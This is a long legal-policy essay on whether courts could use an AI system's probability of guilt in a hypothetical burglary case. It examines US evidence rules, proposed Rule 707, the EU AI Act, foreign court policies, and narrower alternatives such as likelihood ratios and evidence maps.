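Suppose prosecutors want to show Reed's jury the 80%, and his lawyer asks the judge to keep it out. In the United States, the lawyer could cite due process (the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty), the rights to a jury and to confront witnesses, and the rules of evidence. No court is publicly known to have ruled on a probability of guilt calculated by a machine, so both sides would have to argue from cases about laboratory reports, DNA software and risk scores.

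### Cross-examining a model

Reed's lawyer can ask the neighbour how dark it was and whether the man ever turned round, but nobody can put a model under oath or watch it hesitate. The Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, unless the witness is unavailable and the accused had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) applied this rule to laboratory certificates that identified a powder as cocaine.

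In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court extended the rule to an expert who had told the jury what an absent colleague's notes showed. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that lower courts now disagree about whether an expert may even rely on such notes without disclosing them. Most courts seem to think an expert may not.

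All these cases protect the accused from statements by absent people, and a machine is not a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a pin placed automatically on a Google Earth map was not hearsay, because no person had asserted anything. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output either, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Oddly, the law might therefore admit a machine's opinion that Reed is guilty, even though it would exclude the same opinion from an absent technician.

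If the neighbour gave the police a statement and then refused to testify, the jury normally couldn't hear it. But the machine may have read the statement, which could then account for most of the 80%. An expert who presented the figure would be passing on untested testimony without the jury hearing what the neighbour said, which is close to what the Court prohibited in *Smith*.

Supporters can reply that a lawyer can test a model in ways that no one can test a witness. The lawyer can delete the shoe mark, change Reed's address or reverse the order of the documents, and see how far the figure moves. Furman's committee suggests that an opponent might discredit AI output by showing earlier inconsistent results. Repeated tests like these would be more informative than arguing with the model in front of the jury, because the sycophancy that Suttle and Lillis describe could lower the figure even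 if the lawyer's argument were weak.

This is a good reply only if the defence gets the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same file. The defence must also know about earlier runs. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused. If they ran Reed's file five times and got 80%, 78%, 75%, 60% and 35%, they should not be able to show the jury only the first result.

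### Trade secrets and source code

*State v. Loomis* is the best-known case on scores calculated by a secret method. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, rated him a high risk, and its maker would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

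The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that the defendant could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The first point is weak because a defendant who can confirm that the program used his correct age still can't tell whether it gave age too much weight.

The court barred judges from using the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. The written cautions must also mention that the weights are secret and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. A probability of guilt could hardly satisfy these limits, because the verdict determines whether the court can punish Reed at all. Although the state won, *Loomis* is therefore poor authority for showing a jury such a probability.

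Cases about DNA software are a closer comparison, because that evidence is used to help prove guilt. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey used TrueAllele to connect Corey Pickett with a gun and a ski mask found after a fatal shooting. His lawyers wanted their experts to read the program's source code. TrueAllele's maker offered an inspection under strict conditions, including a limit to handwritten notes and $1 million in liability for a breach of confidentiality. It also said that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years.

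The appeal court ordered access under a protective order, which lets experts examine a secret without publishing it. The judges reasoned that a court could not decide whether the program was reliable unless the defence had a meaningful chance to test it. They had examples of problems that outsiders can find. Coding errors in STRmix had affected 60 cases in Queensland. In a federal case in New York, Judge Valerie Caproni, who later sat on Furman's committee, had ordered the city's laboratory to hand over the code of its own program, FST. A defence expert found an undisclosed function in it that discarded some of the data.

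Other courts have sided with the company. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court reversed an order to disclose TrueAllele's code because the defendant had not shown that he needed it. New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). The program's creator, Mark Perlin, had testified, and the judges rejected the argument that the code itself was an accuser whom the defendant had a right to confront.

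Companies argue that testing a program on known samples reveals more than reading its code does. Tests are the better guide to how often a program is wrong, but they can miss an error that appears only in unusual samples. Companies also argue that secrecy protects their investment, but a protective order already deals with most of the commercial risk.

Winning a case like *Pickett* might not help much if the system is a language model. The code only describes how to run the network. What the model has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like code. Reed's experts would need permission to run the model thousands of times, along with information about its training and the exact instructions it received. Jeong and Lee's results show how much the wording of those instructions can matter.

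### A number without reasons

If a witness says she recognised Reed by his coat, his lawyer can produce a photograph of him in a different coat. The lawyer has no such reason to challenge when an AI system reports only an 80% probability of guilt. Federal criminal procedure already requires the prosecution to disclose "the bases and reasons for" an expert's opinions, and a number alone would not meet that requirement.

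Juries don't give reasons either, and European human rights law accepts this within limits. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), a jury had answered yes or no to 32 questions, only four of them about Richard Taxquet, and convicted him of murdering a former government minister. The European Court of Human Rights held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand why they convicted him. The charges, the judge's directions and precise questions can together make this possible. In Taxquet's case they had not, so the court found a violation of his right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

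Showing jurors a probability would make such a verdict harder to understand, because Reed could not tell whether they had believed the neighbour or relied on the number. Professional judges have a stricter duty to explain their decisions, so a Dutch judge who relied on the 80% would have to say what it added to the evidence.

A more recent case shows that courts can give technical evidence too much weight even when nobody has calculated a probability of guilt. Turkish courts convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data showed that he had used a messaging app called ByLock. He never received the raw data, and the courts did not properly answer his arguments about its reliability. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court found that his trial had been unfair. It also objected that the courts had treated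 use of the app as almost automatic proof of guilt.

An AI system could give reasons with its number, but those reasons may not be what produced the number. If the model would have returned 80% without the shoe mark, an explanation that relies on the shoe mark is wrong, however persuasive it sounds. People also give reasons that are not their real ones, as the research on bail judges found, but a court can at least check a model's reasons by changing the case file and running the model again.

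### Race and its proxies

In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the US Supreme Court considered Duane Buck's Texas death sentence. A psychologist called by Buck's own lawyers had told the jury that he was statistically more likely to be violent because he was Black. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." The Court held that calling the psychologist was incompetent lawyering and could have affected the sentence.

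No one would now build a system that asked for Reed's race, but other facts can stand in for it. Suppose that people in two districts carry drugs equally often, but the police search residents of the first district twice as often. Court records will then show about twice as many drug convictions per resident in the first district. A system that took its starting odds from those records would count an address in that district against the accused. If the two districts differ in racial make-up, the address would act as a proxy for race.

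Calibration doesn't remove the problem. Imagine that a system gives each defendant either 95% or 50%, that both figures are correct for two groups of 1,000 defendants, and that courts convict at 91% or above:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants given 95% | 800 (40 innocent) | 400 (20 innocent) |
| Defendants given 50% | 200 (100 innocent) | 600 (300 innocent) |
| Share of innocent defendants convicted | 40 of 140, or 29% | 20 of 320, or 6% |

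An innocent person in group A is more than four times as likely to be convicted as one in group B, although a 95% score means the same probability of guilt in both groups. The makers could reduce the gap by raising the threshold for group A, but then the court would apply different standards of proof to different races. If two groups have different rates of guilt, a system that makes mistakes generally can't be calibrated for both and also have the same error rates for each.

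Juries may also be biased, and their bias is harder to detect. Federal Rule 606(b) generally prevents jurors from testifying about their deliberations. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) for racially biased statements by jurors, but it doesn't cover prejudice that a juror never voices. Researchers can test a model for bias by giving it the same case 10,000 times and changing only the defendant's name. This gives the model an advantage over a jury on this point, provided that someone outside the company can run the test and a court will act on the result.

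### Paying for an expert

Most people accused of burglary can't afford a statistician. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when sanity will be a significant issue at trial. The Court has never settled how far this right extends to other experts.

*Hinton v. Alabama* (2014) shows how inadequate funding can harm a defendant. The state's case against Anthony Ray Hinton for two murders depended on matching bullets to his mother's revolver. His lawyer wrongly believed that the court would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert and hired one he knew was inadequate. Hinton spent nearly 30 years on death row before the state's experts failed to confirm the match and prosecutors dropped the case.

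Reading all of TrueAllele's code at the company's pace would take 17,000 hours and, at a hypothetical $200 an hour, cost $3.4 million. That estimate was always a reason to read only selected parts, and AI coding tools have since made reading code much cheaper. Testing a language model on altered versions of Reed's file might cost very little, but Reed would still need someone to choose the right tests and explain the results to a jury.

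A court could require the prosecution to pay for that person, or exclude the number if nobody does. This would answer most of the objection, but it would also make the system more expensive than its supporters may expect. Strict rules can also hurt poorer defendants. According to the law firm Proskauer, some commenters on a proposed federal rule for machine evidence feared that requiring technical experts would favour litigants with unlimited resources. A defendant who wanted to show the jury an AI analysis in his own favour would have to pay for the expert himself.

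### The jury's own judgment

English and American judges may not direct a jury to convict, even when the evidence permits no other verdict. In the English case *R v Wang* (2005), the police had found a martial arts sword and a knife in a man's bag at a railway station. He said he practised Shaolin martial arts and carried the weapons so that nobody would steal them. The trial judge decided that this was no defence in law and directed the jury to convict. The House of Lords quashed the conviction and held that a judge may never direct a guilty verdict.

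This rule leaves the decision to condemn someone to members of the public, who may refuse. It would make little sense if trials existed only to reach accurate verdicts. American law on lie detectors reflects a similar idea. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, mainly because scientists disagreed about its reliability. Four of the justices added that "the jury is the lie detector", and worried that jurors would hand over their duty to an expert who seemed infallible.

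Supporters of the number reply that it doesn't dictate a verdict. Reed's jurors could see the 80% and still acquit him, as they can after hearing about a DNA match. But a DNA analyst tells jurors about a stain and leaves them to decide what it proves. The 80% is an estimate of how likely Reed is to be guilty, and his guilt is what the jurors have sworn to decide themselves.

How much this matters depends on what a verdict is for. People who see it mainly as a finding of fact will find it hard to justify a wrongful conviction for the sake of keeping the jury's task pure. Wang's jury could have had the power to refuse to convict whether or not it was given a number. Those who see a verdict as a judgment by fellow citizens will object even to an accurate number, so better technology won't settle the disagreement. The argument also has less force in countries without juries, such as the Netherlands.

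### Reed's 80% under the federal rules of evidence

Suppose that the house stood on an army base, so that a federal court tried Reed. A prosecution expert wants to testify that the system put his probability of guilt at 80%. Rule 702, which governs expert evidence, requires the prosecution to show that each of four things is more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
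- The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Whether the 80% figure would help jurors is arguable. Jurors are poor at combining statistics with other evidence, so a sound calculation could help them. But the figure depends partly on an opinion about whether the neighbour was right and whether Reed was lying about being asleep, and federal courts generally don't let experts tell jurors whom to believe.

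A judge would probably find the number unreliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. Nobody knows how often any system is wrong about guilt in contested trials. An expert could describe the system's results on legal problems or invented cases, but would then have to show that those results carry over to a real trial, such as a burglary case with one hesitant neighbour as a witness.

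Even if the prosecution's figure is reliable, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude it when dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or needless repetition substantially outweigh its value as evidence. If the system read only the evidence the jury has heard, the 80% adds no new facts, and jurors may count the shoe mark twice. If it read more, it may have used material that other rules exclude, such as Reed's two convictions for theft, which Rule 404 does not allow as proof that he is the sort of man who steals.

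A judge could fix the second fault by ordering that the system be run again on only the admitted evidence. The first is harder to fix. The prosecution could argue that the figure is useful for the same reason as a good summary of a company's accounts, but an accountant's summary doesn't estimate how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

Under the first part of Rule 704, an opinion is not objectionable just because it embraces the ultimate issue, which is the question the jury has to decide. This helps the prosecution less than it seems to because, according to the rule's official note, other rules still exclude opinions that merely tell the jury what result to reach.

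The second part bars an expert in a criminal case from saying whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. Burglary requires a guilty purpose, so a probability that Reed is guilty of burglary includes an opinion about what he intended. The expert could avoid this by reporting only the probability that Reed was the man in the kitchen.

The expert could instead talk about defendants as a group. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), border officers found methamphetamine hidden in Delilah Diaz's car, and she said she had not known it was there. An agent testified that most couriers know what they are carrying. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Rule 704 allowed this testimony because a statement about "most couriers" was not an opinion about Diaz herself. An expert might therefore try telling Reed's jury that 80% of defendants with files like his had intended to steal.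 This wording might satisfy Rule 704, but it would turn the figure into openly statistical evidence about a group and strengthen the case for excluding it under Rule 403.

All of this assumes that a party offers the number as evidence. If the court bought the system and showed the figure to jurors itself, the closest existing procedure would be Rule 706, which lets a judge appoint an expert. Both sides may question that expert before trial and cross-examine them during it. A judge who consulted the system privately would bypass these safeguards.

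### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to a testifying expert who uses AI. Whether it applies is less clear when a party offers the output directly, or through a technician who ran the program without knowing how it works. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to cover these cases. The version published in August 2025 required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if they would have applied to a human witness giving the same evidence. It exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

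The public could comment until 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Commenters disagreed even about whether the problem existed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 was enough and the proposed rule addressed speculative future needs. The American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL) endorsed the proposal, saying that without it parties could use AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts.

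Other critics supported the rule's aim but objected to its wording. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that "machine-generated" could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, because a rule for AI evidence presented without an expert might look like permission to leave experts out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

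The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and requires notice to the other side. It "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert" who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances.

The rule's draft note is more useful for Reed's case than the rule itself. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data suit the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result. An expert may overcome this by showing that the system has a low error rate,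 but no expert could yet show that for a probability of guilt.

The draft may also have a gap, because it adopts the requirements of Rule 702 but does not mention Rule 704, which bars "an expert witness" from giving opinions about mental states. On a literal reading, a jury could hear a program's direct output about what Reed intended, but not a human expert's opinion about it. A judge could still exclude the output under Rule 403, but it would be better to close the gap in the text.

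The committee decided at its May meeting not to publish the new draft for comment until technical experts had examined it. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, left the rule for further study when it met on 3 and 4 June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee met again in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an account of the meeting that is mostly about deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images passed off as real. A lawyer from OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in future. The committee has a separate draft rule for deepfakes, but only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen anyone challenge a recording or photograph as one.

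Rule 707 was still a draft in early December 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. If they shelve it, Reed's lawyer will have to rely on the existing rules, which are probably enough to exclude the 80% figure if the judge applies them carefully.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union regulates the systems themselves as well as their use. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if police or prosecutors use it to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. A system is also high-risk if it helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to particular facts. This second category would almost certainly include a program that gave judges a probability of guilt, but not one that only scheduled hearings.

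The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems, but their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision, though the system's figure could still anchor the judge who makes it.

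One of the Act's outright bans, which comes close to the proposal, covers systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The exemption would probably cover a figure that started from the shoe mark and the neighbour, but not a prediction that Reed will offend again based only on his profile.

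The ban has applied since February 2025. The duties for these high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, a defendant in an EU country who faced such a number would have to rely mainly on national procedure and the right to a fair trial.

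### Court policies in England, India and South Korea

England's official guidance on AI for judges, updated in October 2025, lets them use it for tasks such as summarising text but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Under the guidance, judges remain personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, but they generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. That is sensible when the work is summarising a long document, but a defendant would need to know if it had included a probability of guilt.

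Defendants in England have been wrongly convicted on computer evidence they could not effectively challenge. Between 1999 and 2015, English courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. Horizon had faults, but the Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions itself, failed to disclose what it knew about them. The law also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants found it almost impossible to prove Horizon's figures wrong, even though these were only sums of money rather than probabilities of guilt. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. In January 2025, the government asked for views on changing the presumption.

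India has no single national rule on how judges use AI, but in July 2025 the Kerala High Court told the state's district courts not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment "under any circumstances". This ban would cover an AI system's probability of guilt if a judge used it to decide a case.

Two years earlier, a judge elsewhere in India had taken a more relaxed approach. In *Jaswinder Singh v. State of Punjab* (2023), Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court refused bail to a man accused of a fatal assault, and asked ChatGPT how courts generally treat bail when an attacker has acted with cruelty. Chitkara said the answer was only meant to give a broader picture of the law and was not an opinion on the facts. A probability might seem more natural in a bail decision than at a trial, because bail depends partly on predictions, such as whether the accused will flee.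 A bail judge can attach conditions to release or reconsider it later, whereas a verdict has to be guilty or not guilty.

South Korea's constitution gives everyone the right to trial by qualified judges, who must decide independently and according to their conscience. In 2025, a study group of Korean judges published guidelines that treat AI as an aid to judges. The country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes extra duties on "high-impact" uses. These include analyzing biometric data for criminal investigations, but the law does not explicitly list helping with verdicts.

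Jury verdicts in Korea are advisory, but a judge who departs from one has to explain why in the written judgment. If both the jury and the judge had seen the 80%, the judge might take the jury's verdict as independent support for a conclusion that both had drawn from the same AI output.

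## What an AI system could report instead of a probability of guilt

The 80% in Reed's case combines a shoe mark, an eyewitness and an alibi, and most objections to it are about combining them. A system that read the same file could report something narrower, such as a likelihood ratio for the mark, a table showing how that ratio changes different starting probabilities, a map of the evidence, or a warning when someone in court makes a statistical mistake. None of these requires the system to choose Reed's prior odds or estimate the probability that the neighbour was right.

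### A likelihood ratio with a range

The ratio of 100 for the shoe mark looks more exact than it is. Suppose the 1 in 200 came from a survey of 1,000 local men's shoes, five of which would have left a mark like this one. With so few matches, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 85, which puts the ratio between about 300 and 40. The system could report:

> The mark is about 100 times more probable if Reed was the burglar than if another local man was. Because the survey was small, the figure could be as low as 40 or as high as 300. It does not allow for a mistake in comparing the shoes, and it does not apply if Reed had been in the kitchen for a lawful reason.

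This gives jurors information they could not work out themselves, and leaves them to assess the neighbour and the alibi. In its 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) advises experts to consider testing how the ratio changes with their assumptions. One assumption here is that Reed wore his two pairs equally often. If he wore the matching pair four days in five, the central figure would be 160.

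The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives stricter advice for England and Wales. An expert with good data may give a precise ratio, but one with limited data should give only the order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". The regulator also says that experts should not see information irrelevant to their task, such as previous convictions. A program that compares shoe marks can easily meet this rule, because it needs only the mark and the shoes.

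Researchers can test such a program on marks from known shoes. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, review a score that punishes confident mistakes. For a reported ratio LR, the cost is:

- log₂(1 + 1/LR) if the shoe did leave the mark
- log₂(1 + LR) if it did not

The score is the average of the two groups' mean penalties. A ratio of 100 receives a penalty of about 0.01 if it supports the correct conclusion and 6.7 if it supports the wrong one. A program that always reports a ratio of 1 scores exactly 1.

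Even a well-tested ratio can mislead a court if it concerns something nobody disputes. In one of ENFSI's examples, a man accused of sexual assault has the victim's DNA on his fingers and says it came from ordinary social contact. A program could report an enormous ratio for the DNA being the victim's. Nobody disputes that, but the court might take the number as strong evidence of the assault.

### Numbers and verbal scales

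Many laboratories put the ratio into words. Examiners at the Netherlands Forensic Institute usually report that findings are "much more probable" if one account is true than if another is. But the words don't have fixed meanings. The table compares ENFSI's example scale, the regulator's scale and the scale in the American DNA guidelines of the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM, 2025).

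| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI | England and Wales | SWGDAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Weak support | Slightly more probable | Limited support |
| 50 | Moderate support | More probable | Limited support |
| 500 | Moderately strong support | Much more probable | Moderate support |
| 5,000 | Strong support | Very much more probable | Moderate support |
| 5 million | Extremely strong support | Beyond the scale | Very strong support |

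"Moderate support" can therefore mean a ratio of 10 in Europe or nearly 10,000 in an American DNA report. With Reed's starting odds of 1 to 25, a ratio of 10 gives a probability of 29%, and a ratio of nearly 10,000 gives 99.75%.

SWGDAM tells laboratories never to describe the strength of evidence in words without also giving the likelihood ratio. The regulator also prefers a number where the data are good enough, but worries that jurors will read more precision into it than the expert intended. An expert who has only experience to go on should therefore use words alone, and nobody should then convert those words into a number. An AI system that reported "moderate support" without a ratio would leave jurors to make that conversion themselves.

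People can even take a verbal description of evidence to mean the opposite of what was intended. SWGDAM describes research by Martire and colleagues in which people took weak evidence of guilt as strong evidence of innocence. Partly for this reason, SWGDAM replaced "weak" with "limited", but it concedes that the change may not be enough.

### A table of starting probabilities

Dawid has used a table to show how one likelihood ratio affects people who start from different probabilities. With a ratio of 100, 1% becomes 50% and 50% becomes 99%. A system could print the same table for Reed, with extra columns for the two ends of the range:

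| Probability of guilt without the shoe mark | If the ratio is 40 | If it is 100 | If it is 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% (the description fits 400 other men) | 9% | 20% | 43% |
| 1% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 3.8% (it fits 25 other men) | 62% | 80% | 92% |
| 50% | 98% | 99% | 99.7% |

The 80% is now one of twelve possible answers, and the fact-finder must decide which row is closest to the truth. This applies Finkelstein and Fairley's method to a shoe mark, so an English judge who followed the Adams rulings might not let jurors use it.

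The bottom row is the most dangerous because a juror may think that Reed either did it or didn't, start at 50% as if it were neutral, and arrive at 99%. Starting at 50% would mean that the other evidence had already narrowed the field to Reed and one other man. A juror could also count the mark twice by choosing a row with the shoes already in mind.

### A map of the evidence

The American jurist John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting evidence in 1913. The chart breaks a case into small claims and shows which evidence supports each one. For Reed, a simple version might look like this:

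| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would change the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reed's shoe left the mark | The pattern and size match | Other local shoes would match too | The survey missed a shoe that is popular on the estate |
| The burglar left the mark | It was on the kitchen floor after the break-in | None | A visitor or workman had worn such shoes there |
| The neighbour saw the burglar | The man was walking away from the house | Nobody saw him inside | The break-in happened at another time |
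| The man was Reed | The description fits him | It also fits 25 other men | The neighbour had a poor view |
| Reed was out that night | Only the claims above | He says he was asleep | His phone records show where he was |

The map shows that nobody has checked the phone, which the fact-finder could not have learned from the 80% figure. The map also leaves the fact-finder to decide how strong each link is.

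Real charts are much larger. Dawid describes an invented robbery in which the evidence includes fibres on a metal grille and blood on a suspect's jumper. David Schum's chart of the case has 97 propositions, partly because it lists each fact separately from the testimony about it. A Bayesian network of the same robbery can show what is irrelevant even before anyone adds numbers. For instance, once the court knows how many robbers there were and who left the fibres, the properties of the fibres are irrelevant to who punched the guard.

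Language models could make such charts quick to draw. *CHARLIE* (2026) presents a system that extracts possible variables from forensic documents, which people who build Bayesian networks otherwise do by hand. In *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to also state the everyday assumption behind each inference. One of their examples is Edith Thompson, an Englishwoman convicted of murder in 1922 after her younger lover killed her husband. The evidence that she had incited him included their secret letters and outings, and one assumption linking this evidence to incitement was that older women tend to dominate. A reader who rejects that assumption can reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

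Shen and colleagues' collection covers 453 Chinese cases, with about 35 such assumptions in each. A language model labelled the cases and people then corrected its work, so they may have missed some of what the model missed.

A map can mislead by looking complete when the system has left out an explanation that nobody mentioned in the file. A reader may also count the entries and treat the tally as odds. Four claims pointing to Reed and one pointing away do not make the odds of guilt 4 to 1, especially if all four depend on the same neighbour.

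### Warnings about statistical errors

Suppose the prosecutor tells the jury that there is only a 1 in 200 chance that another man was the burglar. A system following the trial could send the judge a note:

> The 1 in 200 is the share of local men's shoes that would leave such a mark. It is not the chance that another man was the burglar, which also depends on the rest of the evidence.

The regulator already asks forensic experts to put a similar caution in their reports. A warning system could extend this caution to statements by lawyers and by witnesses such as Meadow, whose multiplication went uncorrected in front of Sally Clark's jury. The system would correct only mistakes in reasoning about the evidence and leave the fact-finder to weigh it.

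No published study seems to have tested whether AI can reliably catch fallacies in a trial. The closest study is *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which includes a test of whether simulated Supreme Court justices challenge bad arguments. For that test, GPT-4o wrote advocates' answers with fallacies of ten kinds, such as confusing correlation with causation. Spotting a fallacy planted in a short written answer is probably easier than catching one in a day of testimony.

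The system may also make the same reasoning mistakes as people. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared 38 models on reasoning problems and found that a larger share of the stronger models' wrong answers matched typical human fallacies. The correlation was moderate, and stronger models may still make fewer mistakes overall. But a judge is most likely to miss the system's mistakes when they are ones the judge would also make.

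A correct warning can also lead jurors to give the evidence too little weight. Most of the students in Thompson and Schumann's study accepted the defence fallacy, so jurors who hear only that the prosecutor misused the 1 in 200 figure may decide that the shoe mark is worthless. If Reed's lawyer claims that it is, the system would have to correct him as readily as it corrects the prosecutor.

### Who should receive the report

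The defence can use almost any of these reports safely, because a lawyer can check a suggestion and reject it. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025) described receiving 12 hours of video, perhaps 10 of them unrelated to the crime, and a case with more than 100,000 records. They saw AI as a way to find the relevant parts and said they would always verify its output.

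A prosecutor deciding whether to charge Reed could see from the map that the police should check his phone first. An article in the American Bar Association's *Criminal Justice* magazine (2026) argues that document-review tools can find evidence that favours the accused and reduce the risk of a wrongful charge, provided the tools are validated and their methods disclosed. A prosecutor could also use the map to decide which gaps to hide, so the defence should receive it too.

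Some experimental evidence on AI help for judges comes from civil cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for courts reviewing claims that the defendant never answered. It checks whether a claim meets each legal requirement and quotes the filings so that the reviewer can verify its answer. In a study with 66 law students, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%, with the largest gains on requirements that took a lot of searching. A criminal judge could use similar help to check whether the neighbour's statement and testimony agree, but the study did not examine how to decide whom to believe.

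Jurors are the riskiest audience because they can't question the system and don't explain how they used its output. They should probably receive only a likelihood ratio, presented by an expert whom both sides can cross-examine, and hear any correction from the judge.

Bodies that review old convictions may have the most to gain, because they have many files and are already looking for doubts. *Murder conviction referred to the Court of Appeal over discrepancies* (2026) reports that the Criminal Cases Review Commission referred a man's case because evidence at his trial differed significantly from evidence at a later retrial. A system that compares transcripts could find such differences and search for other cases involving a discredited witness. According to the commission's *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer* (2026), a court cleared two men because of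 the role the officer Derek Ridgewell had played, almost 55 years after they were convicted as teenagers in January 1972.

People have done such searches by hand. After the cot death cases, according to Dawid, an official review began to examine all 298 convictions of parents or carers for murdering a child in the previous ten years. When he wrote in 2004, reviewers had finished 97 and recommended an appeal or referral in 5. A system could have suggested which files to read first, but it couldn't have found a laboratory result that a pathologist had left out of the file.

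### A system that can only raise doubts

Some of these risks would shrink if the system could report weaknesses in the prosecution's case but not evidence of guilt. If it wrongly raised a doubt, the worst result would be a mistaken acquittal, not a wrongful conviction. It is reasonable for the tool to test only the prosecution's case because the prosecution has the burden of proof. People can also often check a doubt directly, for example by reading the neighbour's first statement, without knowing whether the system is calibrated.

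Tribe's exception is similarly one-sided because it covers only defence calculations. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) calls for a strong presumption that AI used to provide evidence against defendants should be fully interpretable.

However, a system that always looks for doubts may find them in every case. Jeong and Lee describe their lawyer agent as a counterweight that shifts the threshold between guilt and innocence without improving the reasoning. According to their error rates on the Chinese cases, Qwen without the lawyer predicted acquittal about 12 times as often for innocent defendants as for guilty ones. With the lawyer, that ratio fell to 2.6, so each predicted acquittal was much weaker evidence of innocence.

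The more serious objection is that jurors would treat the lack of a reported doubt as evidence of guilt. Suppose the system reports a serious doubt for 60% of innocent defendants and 20% of guilty ones. It then reports none for 40% of the innocent and 80% of the guilty, so this result is twice as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. A juror who had put Reed's odds of guilt at 4 to 1, or 80%, would move to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

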